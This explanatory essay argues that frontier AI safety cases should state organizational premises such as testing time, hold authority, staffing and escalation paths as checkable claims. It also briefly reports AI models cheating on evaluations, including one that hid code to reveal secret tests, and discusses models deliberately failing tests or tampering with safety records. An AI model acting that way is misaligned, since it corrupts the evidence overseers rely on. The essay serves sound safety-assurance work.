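# Organizational conditions as explicit claims in frontier AI safety cases

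## Safety cases and the developer behind them

A safety case is a reasoned argument for treating a system as safe enough to use in a particular setting, together with the evidence behind each step. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries write safety cases to explain to a regulator, or to their own boards, why they think it is acceptable to go ahead. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Elsewhere, companies mostly showed that they were safe by following design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against relying on rules alone, since a company could comply with them without looking hard at what might go wrong in its own plant. The reviewer of a safety case instead treats the system as unsafe until the company has argued convincingly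 that it is safe.

Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been adapting safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Most of a safety case concerns the model's capabilities, behavior and safeguards. But the case also relies on facts about the company, such as who ran the tests, how long they had, and whether they could get a release stopped because of the results. An organizational premise is a condition inside the developer that must hold for the safety argument to hold. Safety cases tend to leave these premises unstated.

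### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the method, has the developer write the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines the case, which then goes to the decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator. A regulator may both review the case and make the decision. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, presents the process as a loop. The writer sends the case to a red team, which looks for flaws and either returns it with objections or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also send it back.

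Buhl, Sett and colleagues divide a safety case into four components, and they illustrate each with a sketch for an imaginary model.

- Scope is the set of conditions under which the argument is valid. It includes a specification of the system (how the developer trained it, who can use it, what safeguards are in place) and a list of assumptions. The assumptions in the sketch allow for a year of improvement in prompting and in the software that users build around the model, and for some further training. Once the model outruns those allowances, the developer has to write a new case.
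- Objectives define "safe enough". The sketch sets the limit at a probability of one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more.
- Arguments are a hierarchy of claims which, if true, together imply that the developer has met the objectives. A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that needs support. The developer should also give its confidence in each one.
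- Evidence is the material under the claims, such as test results and red-team reports, with an account of how people produced it.

The objectives of a safety case have to be about outcomes. "We tested the model with the best available techniques" describes a process, and a developer could prove it without showing that anything is safe. Nearly all organizational premises are also facts about process, so they can't be the conclusion of a safety case. "The testers had eight weeks", for example, can only be a reason to believe the test results.

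A safety case covers one system, whereas a safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and reducing severe risks across all the frontier models it builds. The framework typically names levels of dangerous capability at which the company will add protections. A developer can use its framework inside the case by arguing that the new model falls below all the named levels, but Buhl, Sett and colleagues point out that this argument is incomplete. The case must also explain why a model below those levels is safe enough to release, since a company could follow its policy exactly even if the policy were badly chosen.

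### How the two notations treat an assumption

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Both let a reader trace a top-level claim down to its supporting evidence. They differ in how they show statements that have no supporting argument.

In GSN, a claim is called a "goal". A "strategy" explains how the author breaks a goal into smaller goals, and a "solution" at the bottom points to a piece of evidence. Arrows with solid heads link these elements, and arrows with hollow heads link them to other kinds of notes at the side. A context note specifies the setting or defines a term. An assumption, marked with the letter A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A small diamond marks a goal whose argument still has to be supplied.

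The three main elements of CAE are claims, arguments and evidence. An argument links a claim to its evidence and gives the reason the evidence is enough. The basic form has no symbol for an assumption, so an author either works it into the wording or writes it as a claim with no support beneath it. Many users also attach a side-claim to the argument, stating a condition that must be true for the argument to be valid. Because a side-claim is a claim, it can have its own evidence.

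A simple argument shows the difference: the model cannot materially help a cyberattack, because it failed these tests.

| Statement | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot materially help a cyberattack | Goal | Claim |
| A model that fails at the tasks an attacker needs is of little use to the attacker | Strategy, with a justification | Argument |
| The test results | Solution | Evidence |
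| Users reach the model only through the company's own service | Context | Wording of the claim, or a side-claim |
| The testers had enough time: merely stated | Assumption | Claim with nothing beneath it |
| The testers had enough time: argued for | Goal with its own solution | Side-claim with its own evidence |

The last two rows contain the same sentence, but they differ in whether a reviewer can ask to see the records. The author has to make that choice, because the notation doesn't determine it, and a tidy diagram can omit the question entirely. Feakins and colleagues found something close to this in a published CAE framework that linked a claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks directly to evidence, with no argument in between. The missing argument would have had to explain why the system's failure on the tests shows inability, so a reader would have looked there for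 the conditions under which people ran them.

### Four premises under one argument

Safety researchers call the cyberattack example an inability argument. Its well-known weakness is that a model may fail a test either because it can't do the task or because the testers didn't manage to get it to. Testers call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation", and the better the elicitation, the stronger the evidence from a failed test that the model can't do the task. The quality of elicitation depends partly on technique and partly on four things about the developer.

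The time premise is that the testers had long enough, with a version of the model close enough to the released one, to find what was there and to follow up results that looked odd. There is some direct evidence that schedules affect this. In the version history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) keeps a 2024 review of its own compliance, in which the company admitted finishing a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said that the extra days had given better elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The lapse was small, and Anthropic judged that it posed minimal risk. Still, this is a developer reporting that its own timetable had been working against the quality of its tests. (A longer interval also means fewer tests, so the remedy had a price.)

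The authority premise is that a named person or group had hold authority, meaning they could delay or stop the training run or the release and were in a position to use that power. Without hold authority, a worrying test result changes nothing, and an outsider can't infer from a release what the tests found. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic held back a model the month that essay appeared. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. This is good evidence that the chief executive can stop a release, but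 much weaker evidence that anyone below him can.

The staffing premise is that enough competent people did the work. For the cyberattack argument, they must know how real intrusions proceed, because a tester without that knowledge may give the model the wrong tasks or fail to notice that it nearly completed a relevant one.

The escalation premise is that a concern could get from the person who noticed it to someone who could act on it in time. The route it takes is the escalation path. Hold authority is of little use if the person who has it never hears about an odd result, or hears a softened version after launch.

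Production pressure is commercial or schedule pressure that makes safety work look like delay. It affects all four premises at once. Moving a launch date earlier shortens testing, pulls staff onto the product, makes a hold more expensive and makes people who bring bad news less welcome. The premises are therefore likely to fail together, and a reviewer who counts them as four independent protections will be too confident. Anthropic concedes in its company-wide safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that work on reducing risk can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

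The inability argument about cyberattacks no longer works for the strongest models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use the capability to do harm. An argument from safeguards depends more on the organization, because people have to keep the safeguards running. For example, the system specification in the sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues includes an AI assistant that will flag suspected misuse "to a member of staff". This is listed alongside the number of parameters, as though it were a technical property of the model, but it is true only if that member of staff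 exists, has time to read the flags and can act on them.

### Why the premises can fail after the signature

The company around a trained model keeps changing, even though the model itself stays the same until someone retrains it. People resign, managers merge teams, and a new product takes up the reviewers' time.

Some premises in a safety case describe past events and cannot become false later. The claim that testers had eight weeks in the spring may turn out to have been wrong from the start, but it cannot stop being true by the autumn. Other premises must stay true for as long as the model is in use. For example, someone must keep reading the monitoring alerts, and someone must remain able to withdraw the model. Signing the case does not ensure that these conditions will continue to hold, which is one reason to put a time limit on it.

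OpenAI provided a possible example in the summer of 2026. The Financial Times reported that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If a safety case signed in June had relied on that team to investigate new warnings, an outside reader could not have told by August whether the case still held, and no test of the model would have helped. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May, lists the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, which shows that written policy, like a safety case, can depend on a post or a team.

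### Where developers stand at the end of 2026

Google has gone furthest in making safety cases a formal requirement. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in February of that year that it would make a model with critical capabilities generally available only if a corporate governance body approved the safety case. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps a reworded version of this rule. It defines "critical capability levels" as those at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Once a model reaches one, Google must add a safety case to its assessment of the remaining risk, and "the appropriate governance function" must find that risk acceptable before an external release. The same applies before high-risk internal uses of models that can greatly speed up AI research.

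Google devotes one paragraph to its own organization. It describes the company's governance structure as well established and comprehensive, with clearly allocated responsibilities and escalation procedures. In GSN, this description would be an assumption because Google gives no evidence for it.

Anthropic does much of the same work under other names. Version 3.4 of its policy, effective July 2026, uses the phrase "safety case" only in the record of past changes. The company recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that risks are contained, and it commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, so it is broader than a safety case for a single system, but it takes a similar form. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, the argument about misaligned models (models that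 pursue goals their developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. They include "Threat modeling is sufficient", which concerns the quality of the analysts' own work. None of the eight headings mentions testing time, staffing or the power to stop a release. Anthropic has rules on several of these matters, including a named officer who oversees resources and more than one way for staff to report breaches, but it keeps them in the policy.

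OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, does not use the term "safety case", but it comes close to requiring one. In it, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". A change in staffing or authority could be such a condition, but OpenAI's examples of what would lead it to update a model's report are further training, riskier uses of the model and serious incidents.

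OpenAI became more explicit in September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company said it was working on a framework to codify the practice and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". That description fits the view of Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, who wrote that full and correct safety cases are not yet possible because nobody yet knows how to make robust arguments that frontier systems are safe.

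Outside review is also at an early stage. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would begin evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. The protocols provide for discussions with employees. Outsiders might learn from these whether the testers had the time they needed.

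## How to find organizational assumptions and write them as claims

An outsider who interviews a developer's staff can check a premise about the company only if someone has stated it. Researchers disagree about whether a safety case is the right place to state such premises.

### Whether organizational claims belong in the case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues' rule that a safety case has to be about outcomes applies only to the conclusion, so it is not a reason to exclude organizational claims from the rest of the argument. They accept "documentation of plans, policies, and processes" as evidence, including internal governance structures and incident response plans, and they put assumptions in the statement of scope. Neither arrangement requires anyone to argue for the fact in question. For example, a chart of a company's committees is good evidence that the committees exist, but the claim that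 one of them can delay a launch needs separate support.

Feakins and colleagues draw on conventional safety engineering. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one step of the argument. They think work on frontier AI relies too heavily on that step, with developers calling a model safe because they looked for problems at release and found none. One paper they criticize is *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Feakins and colleagues read it as implying that arguments from organizational and training culture are relevant only to "low-capability systems". They reply that the opposite may be true, since a more capable and more opaque system is more likely to need a safe organization around it.

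Other writing from the institute only partly fits this reading. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a post that accompanied a 2024 paper, says a full case for a current system would also include "sociotechnical arguments", such as that the developer has an appropriate safety culture and that the relevant staff have the right knowledge and training. For more capable systems, the post discusses safeguards against misuse and models that might deliberately fail their tests, but it doesn't mention culture again. This could mean that culture stops mattering, but it is at least as likely that AISI had moved on to problems it found harder.

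The view that the critics attribute to Hilton and colleagues has some merit. If a model is barely dangerous, modest evidence is enough, and having careful, well-trained staff may be a useful part of it. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, even an excellent culture can't give a reviewer enough confidence. The safety case then has to rest on stronger evidence, such as safeguards that outsiders have tried and failed to break.

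Still, a premise can be too weak to support an argument but important enough that the argument fails without it. Suppose a model can't help with a cyberattack, but the testers rushed the evaluation. The company doesn't know that the model is harmless, but releasing it hurts nobody. Now suppose the model can help, and the company relies on staff who read misuse alerts and cut off attackers. If a manager has moved those staff to another project, attackers can get through. The state of the organization mostly affects what anyone can know about the weaker model, but with the stronger model it also affects whether attackers are stopped.

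That favors Feakins and colleagues' view, although they offer it tentatively and without evidence. Their phrase "safe organisational contexts" is also no easier to check than "good culture". It is more useful to make the narrower claim that an argument from safeguards depends on particular people doing particular jobs.

One way to keep this distinction clear is to write two linked arguments, as safety engineers sometimes do. The safety argument is about the system, and the confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting each part of the safety argument. Claims about how long the testers had, or who reviewed their work, go in the confidence argument. The claim that someone will read the alerts goes in the safety argument, beside the safeguard that depends on it. The safety argument's conclusion can still be about outcomes, even though one of its supporting claims is about the organization.

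### Tracing the premises

Nobody can list every fact about a company that might matter, so the search needs a starting point. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson starts from the assumptions people made when they judged a system safe. She sorts them into three types, which apply to an AI developer as follows.

- The models and assumptions behind the original decisions are correct. For a cyber evaluation, this means that the people who chose the test tasks understood how attackers work.
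- People build, operate and maintain the system as its designers assumed. The testers ran the tests that the report describes, and staff read the alerts that the monitor raises.
- Later changes do not break the models and assumptions. Nobody has found a way around the review process, for instance, or quietly raised the level at which an alert reaches a person.

A change of the last kind preceded the 1984 release of toxic gas from the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Staff had turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the chemical at a safe temperature, probably to save money. They had also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match the higher temperature, which removed the chance of an early warning.

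Most organizational assumptions look dull before an accident. Airliners carry a device called TCAS that warns pilots of a coming collision and tells them whether to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that two controllers would be on duty on the ground, that pilots would obey the device if a controller contradicted it, and that airlines would train pilots to do so. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. Leveson reports that the Swiss control center had for some time been breaking the two-controller rule at night. A glance at the night roster would have exposed this. The airline involved had long failed to provide the training, and either nobody was responsible for checking or whoever was responsible did not check. Nobody knows whether pilots had disobeyed the device before, because nobody had looked.

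The evidence at the bottom of a safety case is a good place to look for organizational assumptions. For each item, the author asks what must be true of the developer for the item to have any value. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind AISI's post, sets out in CAE notation the argument that a model cannot materially help cyberattackers. It divides the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, then chooses test tasks to stand in for each scenario and measures how the model performs. The table applies the question to five pieces of the paper's evidence.

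| Evidence in the template | Fact about the developer that the evidence depends on |
|---|---|
| Expert input on which attacks to consider | Someone involved knew of methods that governments keep secret |
| Expert opinion that the test tasks resemble real attacks | The people choosing the tasks had nothing to gain from the model failing them |
| Independent review of the test results | The reviewers saw the full records and could report an error without the test team's consent |
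| Report on how the testers drew out the model's abilities | The testers stopped because more effort was yielding little, and not because the launch date had arrived |
| Protocol for taking the model offline | Someone on duty has the power to use it and would do so at the cost of revenue |

Goemans and colleagues record several of these weaknesses as defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. They note that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly at, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. They also say that testers aiming for the highest standard should continue until their efforts "begin to yield diminishing returns", but the template contains no claim that the schedule allowed testers to continue that long.

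Asking the same question also turns up the risk of sabotage. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, note that attacks on the assurance infrastructure can themselves create risk. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers make separate arguments about AI that misbehaves on its own and about a rogue insider. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model that helps with AI research could manipulate work relevant to safety. Both dangers apply to test records, because a log of failed attacks provides little assurance if a resentful employee or the model under test could have edited it.

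Working back from the evidence works less well for finding premises about approvals and handovers, which may leave no trace until they go wrong. For these, Leveson asks how each control that management relies on could fail, and distinguishes four ways. One example of a control is the rule that a reviewer from outside the test team must approve the cyber results before release.

- Nobody applies the control. A manager classes the new version as a minor update, so it never goes to review.
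- Someone applies it wrongly. The reviewer approves the results without knowing enough to see what is wrong with them.
- It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The reviewer sees the results before engineers make a last change to the model, or after the company has announced a launch date.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long. Reviews may drag on until engineers find ways around them, a risk that Leveson found in the approval system NASA set up after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

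A company could easily skip a review by misclassifying an update. The Model Republic newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites Google's commitment to evaluate a model whenever an update brings "meaningful new" capabilities. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Someone had to judge whether that update was meaningful, and the commitment depended on that judgment being sound.

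The opposite of each failure is a premise, such as "every version with changed weights or tools goes to review". Leveson also looks for duties that two groups share, because each group may assume the other is doing the work. Responding to misuse alerts that concern both the security and safety teams is an obvious candidate.

A little evidence suggests that a structured search finds things people had missed. Leveson describes how Dokas and colleagues applied an extension of her method to a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs. The plant's staff had been using only six of them, and management thought 14 important enough to add to its safety system. That extension concentrates on physical signs, though, so the result only weakly supports using the method on an organization.

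### Writing a premise as a claim

The search for organizational assumptions produces statements such as "the safety team is adequately resourced". No record could disprove this statement, because the author can always reply that the resources were adequate.

Leveson's notes on TCAS show how much more precise an assumption can be. One requirement was that the device work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. Beside it she recorded the assumption that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would go no higher in the next 20 years. Counting aircraft is enough to check whether that still holds. The notes also link each assumption to the design decisions that depend on it, so engineers know what to recalculate if it fails.

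Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, describe software that checks the meaning of safety arguments. So that the software can do this, they reduce each statement to the form "Object O satisfies property P in environment E". The environment is easy to forget. In one of their examples, a father has to decide whether a college student is a safe enough driver to take his son to a football game. A driver's license from a different state is weaker support than it looks, because it comes from the wrong environment. For the same reason, a staffing record from the previous release is weaker support for a claim about the current one.

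Claims about organizations need more parts because staff come and go and often have a stake in whether the claim is found true. A usable claim states who must meet which condition, how much is enough, and over what period. It also names the decision that relies on it, the evidence for it, and an owner who must report when it stops being true. Leveson suggests that an independent group may have to do this kind of monitoring, because project managers are under conflicting pressures.

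"The safety team is adequately resourced" contains at least two claims, because the team has one job before release and another afterward. The figures in this rewritten version are invented.

| Part of the claim | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Reviewers who took no part in running the tests | Staff on duty for misuse alerts |
| Condition | Read the transcripts of the model's failed attempts | Examine the alerts that the monitor marks as serious |
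| Threshold | All 3,000 transcripts, at an average of ten minutes or more each | At least 95% of each week's alerts within four hours |
| Period | 1 to 28 June | From release until the company withdraws the model |
| Decision | Accepting the cyber results as grounds for release | Keeping the model available |
| Evidence | The review log, and internal audit's check of a sample | Records of the alert queue, and one unannounced test alert a month |
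| Owner | Head of evaluations | Head of misuse response |

Neither version includes the number of people on the team. Once the work is finished, the author can claim that the team did it, which is closer to what a reviewer wants to know than a headcount. The headcount is still useful for checking the claim. At ten minutes each, 3,000 transcripts take 500 hours, which is slightly more than three people working full time can do in four weeks. If the staff roster shows two people at half time, the log can't be right.

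The thresholds need reasons as well. For example, if an author got the figure of ten minutes by timing some careful readings, they should say so. Without a reason, the figure is as arbitrary as "adequate", although a critic can at least see the number and object to it.

Precision also has a drawback, because staff who must deal with 95% of alerts within four hours have a reason to close them quickly. The monthly test alert is partly meant to catch staff who close it within the time limit without noticing that it describes a serious attack.

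The amount of work this would take is uncertain. Leveson argues that engineers already consider most safety assumptions during development but don't write them down. She documented the assumptions behind TCAS while helping to certify it and reports that the effort was not unreasonable, though she describes this as anecdotal.

### Which premises to assume, argue for or monitor

An author needs to sort the premises, because treating every one this way would overwhelm the reader. An early version of Leveson's method, applied to NASA's new approval system, produced 250 potential risks, most of which did not need continual checking.

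Her test is whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She deliberately avoids asking how likely the failure is, because engineers have often used a low estimate as a reason to do nothing. One of her examples is the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787. The estimate was one event in ten million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. The probability of a reorganization or a resignation would be even harder to estimate, and nobody needs an estimate to see that either could happen.

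An author can leave a premise as a bare assumption if it is true by definition or could not plausibly fail. Goemans and colleagues leave several claims unsupported in their safety case template. One is that all possible attacks are either conventional or novel, which is true by definition because they treat the two as opposites. Another is that they have identified all the key reasons why testers might fail to draw out a model's abilities, which could well be false. In a real safety case, the author should argue for this second claim, if only by recording who looked for other reasons and how.

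A premise needs an argument if it could plausibly be false and the conclusion would be much weaker without it. It also needs monitoring if it has to stay true after release, unlike a premise about a finished event. Monitoring requires a warning sign that people can observe before harm occurs, which safety engineers call a leading indicator. A monitored premise still needs an argument, because on the day of release someone has to show that the staff who will read the alerts exist.

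Some premises fit none of these treatments well. For example, "Staff feel free to raise concerns" matters a great deal and could be false, but good evidence for it is hard to get, so the author may have to leave it as an assumption. In GSN it would then carry the same letter A as a statement that nobody could doubt. The author should therefore note that the support is missing and lower the stated confidence in whatever depends on it.

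### Ranking the evidence

The evidence for an organizational claim, from weakest to strongest, is a written policy, records of what people did, their behavior in a drill or a real dispute, and independent confirmation.

A policy can show what management wanted, or wanted others to believe it wanted, when the policy was written, but not what people do. The operating manual at Bhopal told staff never to fill the tanks above half their volume and to use safety equipment for hazardous work, but staff filled the tanks past that limit and did hazardous work without the equipment. Leveson concludes that a company needs a way to measure how well people follow its safety policy and whether that changes over time. The same limit applies to AI developers' policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes their accountability provisions as "intentions" to set up internal and external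 oversight.

People may also disagree about what a policy means. Model Republic describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework. The company replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards against misalignment to apply only if a model also showed long-range autonomy, which it says it has no robust way to evaluate. Two commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body existed to settle the question before release. A reviewer who accepted the framework as evidence would first have had to decide whose reading to accept.

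Records of practice include staff rosters, alert logs, meeting minutes and reviewers' comments. The best are kept for some other purpose, since nobody had a reason to improve them for the safety case. A reviewer should expect to find failures in them. A log of 200 approvals without an objection may mean that the work was excellent, or that the people approving it were not reading it.

Ordinary records are weak evidence of how people behave when safety conflicts with other goals. A drill can test part of this, for example by sending a false report of a serious attack at three in the morning and timing how long the person on duty takes to cut off the account. A real dispute is better evidence, because the people in it had something to lose. If the head of testing asked for two more weeks and the head of product objected, the outcome is better evidence of who has authority than any organization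 chart. But disputes are rare, and each shows only what happened once, under the managers at the time. A lack of disputes is hard to interpret, because staff may have had nothing to object to or may have been afraid to object.

The value of independent confirmation depends on what the outsider confirms. Goemans and colleagues suggest governance audits, including audits against the ISO 42001 standard for managing AI, as indirect evidence that testers drew out a model's abilities properly. If the auditor establishes only that a procedure exists, the audit adds little to the developer's written policy. An outsider who has watched a drill or read the minutes of a dispute adds much more, so an insider's detailed record of a real disagreement can be better evidence than an independent certificate.

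Evidence meant to confirm a claim can also count against the developer. Two years before the Bhopal accident, auditors reported most of the practices that later led to it, but Union Carbide did not make sure anyone corrected them. An author who cited that audit as a sign of good oversight would have been citing evidence that the plant was dangerous. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already believed. A list of policies and audits that nobody has read closely would be an example.

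### What developers publish about themselves

Outsiders have almost no safety cases to examine. In January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* observed that frontier companies had not yet published any. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues noted that developers did not make safety cases for their general-purpose models available, although customers could use such cases to build their own safety arguments. Developers instead publish frameworks and risk reports.

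*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the version of Google's framework then in force, which allowed external and large-scale internal deployments "only after the appropriate governance function determines the safety case" to be "adequate". This gives the decision and a condition, but a usable claim also needs the names of the people who decide, instead of "appropriate", and a threshold, instead of "adequate". The framework also leaves its own reviewers unnamed, describing them only as "the appropriate corporate governance bodies".

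The same evaluation gave the framework 12% for safety culture. It gave the tone-from-the-top component of that score 10% and called for more substantial commitments to managing risk. Because these scores rate a document, they are good evidence that Google had published little about its culture, but hardly any evidence of what that culture is like.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is closer to a safety case, but its claim that "Threat modeling is sufficient" has the same fault as "adequately resourced", because it sets no threshold. To make the claim testable, Anthropic would need to state who did the threat modeling, which outsiders then searched for a missing threat, how long they had and what they found. Anthropic's rules about its own organization are in its policy, and a policy is the weakest kind of evidence. The company has published at least one record of practice, an admission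 that it finished a round of evaluations three days late, which is credible partly because it was mildly embarrassing.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is more specific in one respect because it names a post, the Head of Preparedness. A named post is easier to check than an "appropriate governance function". But after the dispute over whether the preparedness team still existed, an outsider would also want a record showing that someone is doing the job.

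None of these published statements gives a headcount or describes a disagreement and how it ended. Developers have fair reasons to keep some of this private, since an attacker could exploit knowing how few people read misuse alerts on a Sunday night. Companies could put such figures in a confidential version for reviewers and still publish the name of the body that decides and the rule it follows. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues for disclosure partly because it creates a "verifiable record" against which outsiders can assess later claims and practices. For example, if Google had named its governance function, a former employee could say whether it met.

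## Claims about testing time

In the cyberattack example, the time premise was that the testers had enough time to find out what the model could do. To argue for this premise, an author has to know what testers use the time for.

### What testers do with the time

Elicitation takes up much of the testing time. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its security experts asked the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser. The model needed 29 hours to succeed, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. If the experts had stopped the run after a day, they would have recorded a failure. The experts then realized that the browser they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12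 hours.

Testers also need time to read the results. In the transcripts of a protein test, OpenAI's staff found that some interim versions of the model had used the name of a software setting to work out how many correct answers each question had. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June, than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR's measurement of the model's abilities depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, so a raw score would have been of little use. Some errors surface only after release. For example, OpenAI corrected a set of Astra's health scores 19 days after launch because it had misconfigured the test.

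Studies with human participants are slower. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task, such as laboratory work, with and without the model's help, and more computers don't make the participants work faster. Some human work can happen before the model exists. For example, 12 biologists with PhDs answered a set of OpenAI's troubleshooting questions, and the company can compare each new model's score with theirs. A developer can also avoid waiting by assuming that the model has the dangerous capability. OpenAI treated Astra as highly capable in biology as a precaution, and noted that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

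When testers find a fault, engineers have to repair it and the testers have to check the repair. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gives an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested an early variant of Astra's successor with OpenAI's external filters switched off. The model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused in the same test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. The variants with all their filters on had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection.

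### Why a count of days is a poor claim

A reviewer can't tell from the claim "The testers had 20 days" how many tests they could run at once, or whether they had the right version of the model. A company could make the claim true without learning anything more, for example by handing the model over early with too few machines to run it on. Even an accurate count of days can overstate access. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for signs of deception, but it had only two days of fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read.

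A safety case is better if it claims that the testing time was sufficient and says what it was sufficient for. For example, it could state, "Before the release decision, the testers finished the planned tests, analyzed the results, and repeated on the released version every test that a repair could have affected." Records could show this claim to be false.

The number of days spent testing is hard to dispute, whereas testers under production pressure can persuade themselves that whatever they managed to do was sufficient. An author should therefore claim that the testing time was sufficient and give the number of days as part of the evidence. A company could also set a minimum number of days in advance and require a written reason for going below it.

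Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) must give evaluation teams time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, but it sets no fixed minimum. It also requires adequate time for outside evaluators. A developer could justify a shorter period if, for example, its tests were already built and debugged, but it would have to show how long the remaining work takes.

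### A budget for testing

A simple budget is enough for a first estimate:

Time needed = (test work ÷ parallel capacity) + analysis + repair and retest

Test work is the total length of all the runs, and parallel capacity is how much of that work the testers' machines can do in a day. Suppose a cyber evaluation has 400 tasks, the model gets ten attempts at each, and each attempt takes six hours. That makes 24,000 hours of test work. If the machines can run 200 attempts at once for 20 usable hours a day, they complete 4,000 hours of test work daily. These figures and those in the table are invented.

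| Stage | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 24,000 hours at 4,000 hours a day | 6 |
| Analysis | Reading transcripts, looking for cheating, correcting scores | 8 |
| Repair | Fixing the faults that the analysis found | 4 |
| Retest | Repeating half the runs (3 days) and analyzing them (3 days) | 6 |
| Total | | 24 |

Doubling the number of machines saves three days on the first runs and a day and a half on the retest, which brings the total down to 19.5 days. Even with unlimited machines, testing would take 15 days, because people have to read the results and fix the faults. If the launch plan allows 12 days, the company has to speed up the analysis or repairs, move the date, or drop some tests along with the claims that depend on them.

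The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. It assumes that the testers can divide the work freely, but a 29-hour run on one machine doesn't finish sooner because other machines are idle. If a human study takes 30 days, the whole evaluation takes at least 30 days, even if the study starts immediately. The budget also allows for only one round of repairs. If the retest reveals another fault, the company needs about ten more days. The time for analysis depends on the number of qualified reviewers, which belongs in the staffing claim.

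### A stopping rule for elicitation

The budget covers a planned set of tests, but elicitation has no natural end, because a tester can always try another prompt or give the model another tool. Goemans and colleagues proposed that testers should continue until returns diminish. To apply this standard, testers can record the best score so far after each day and stop when extra days hardly raise it.

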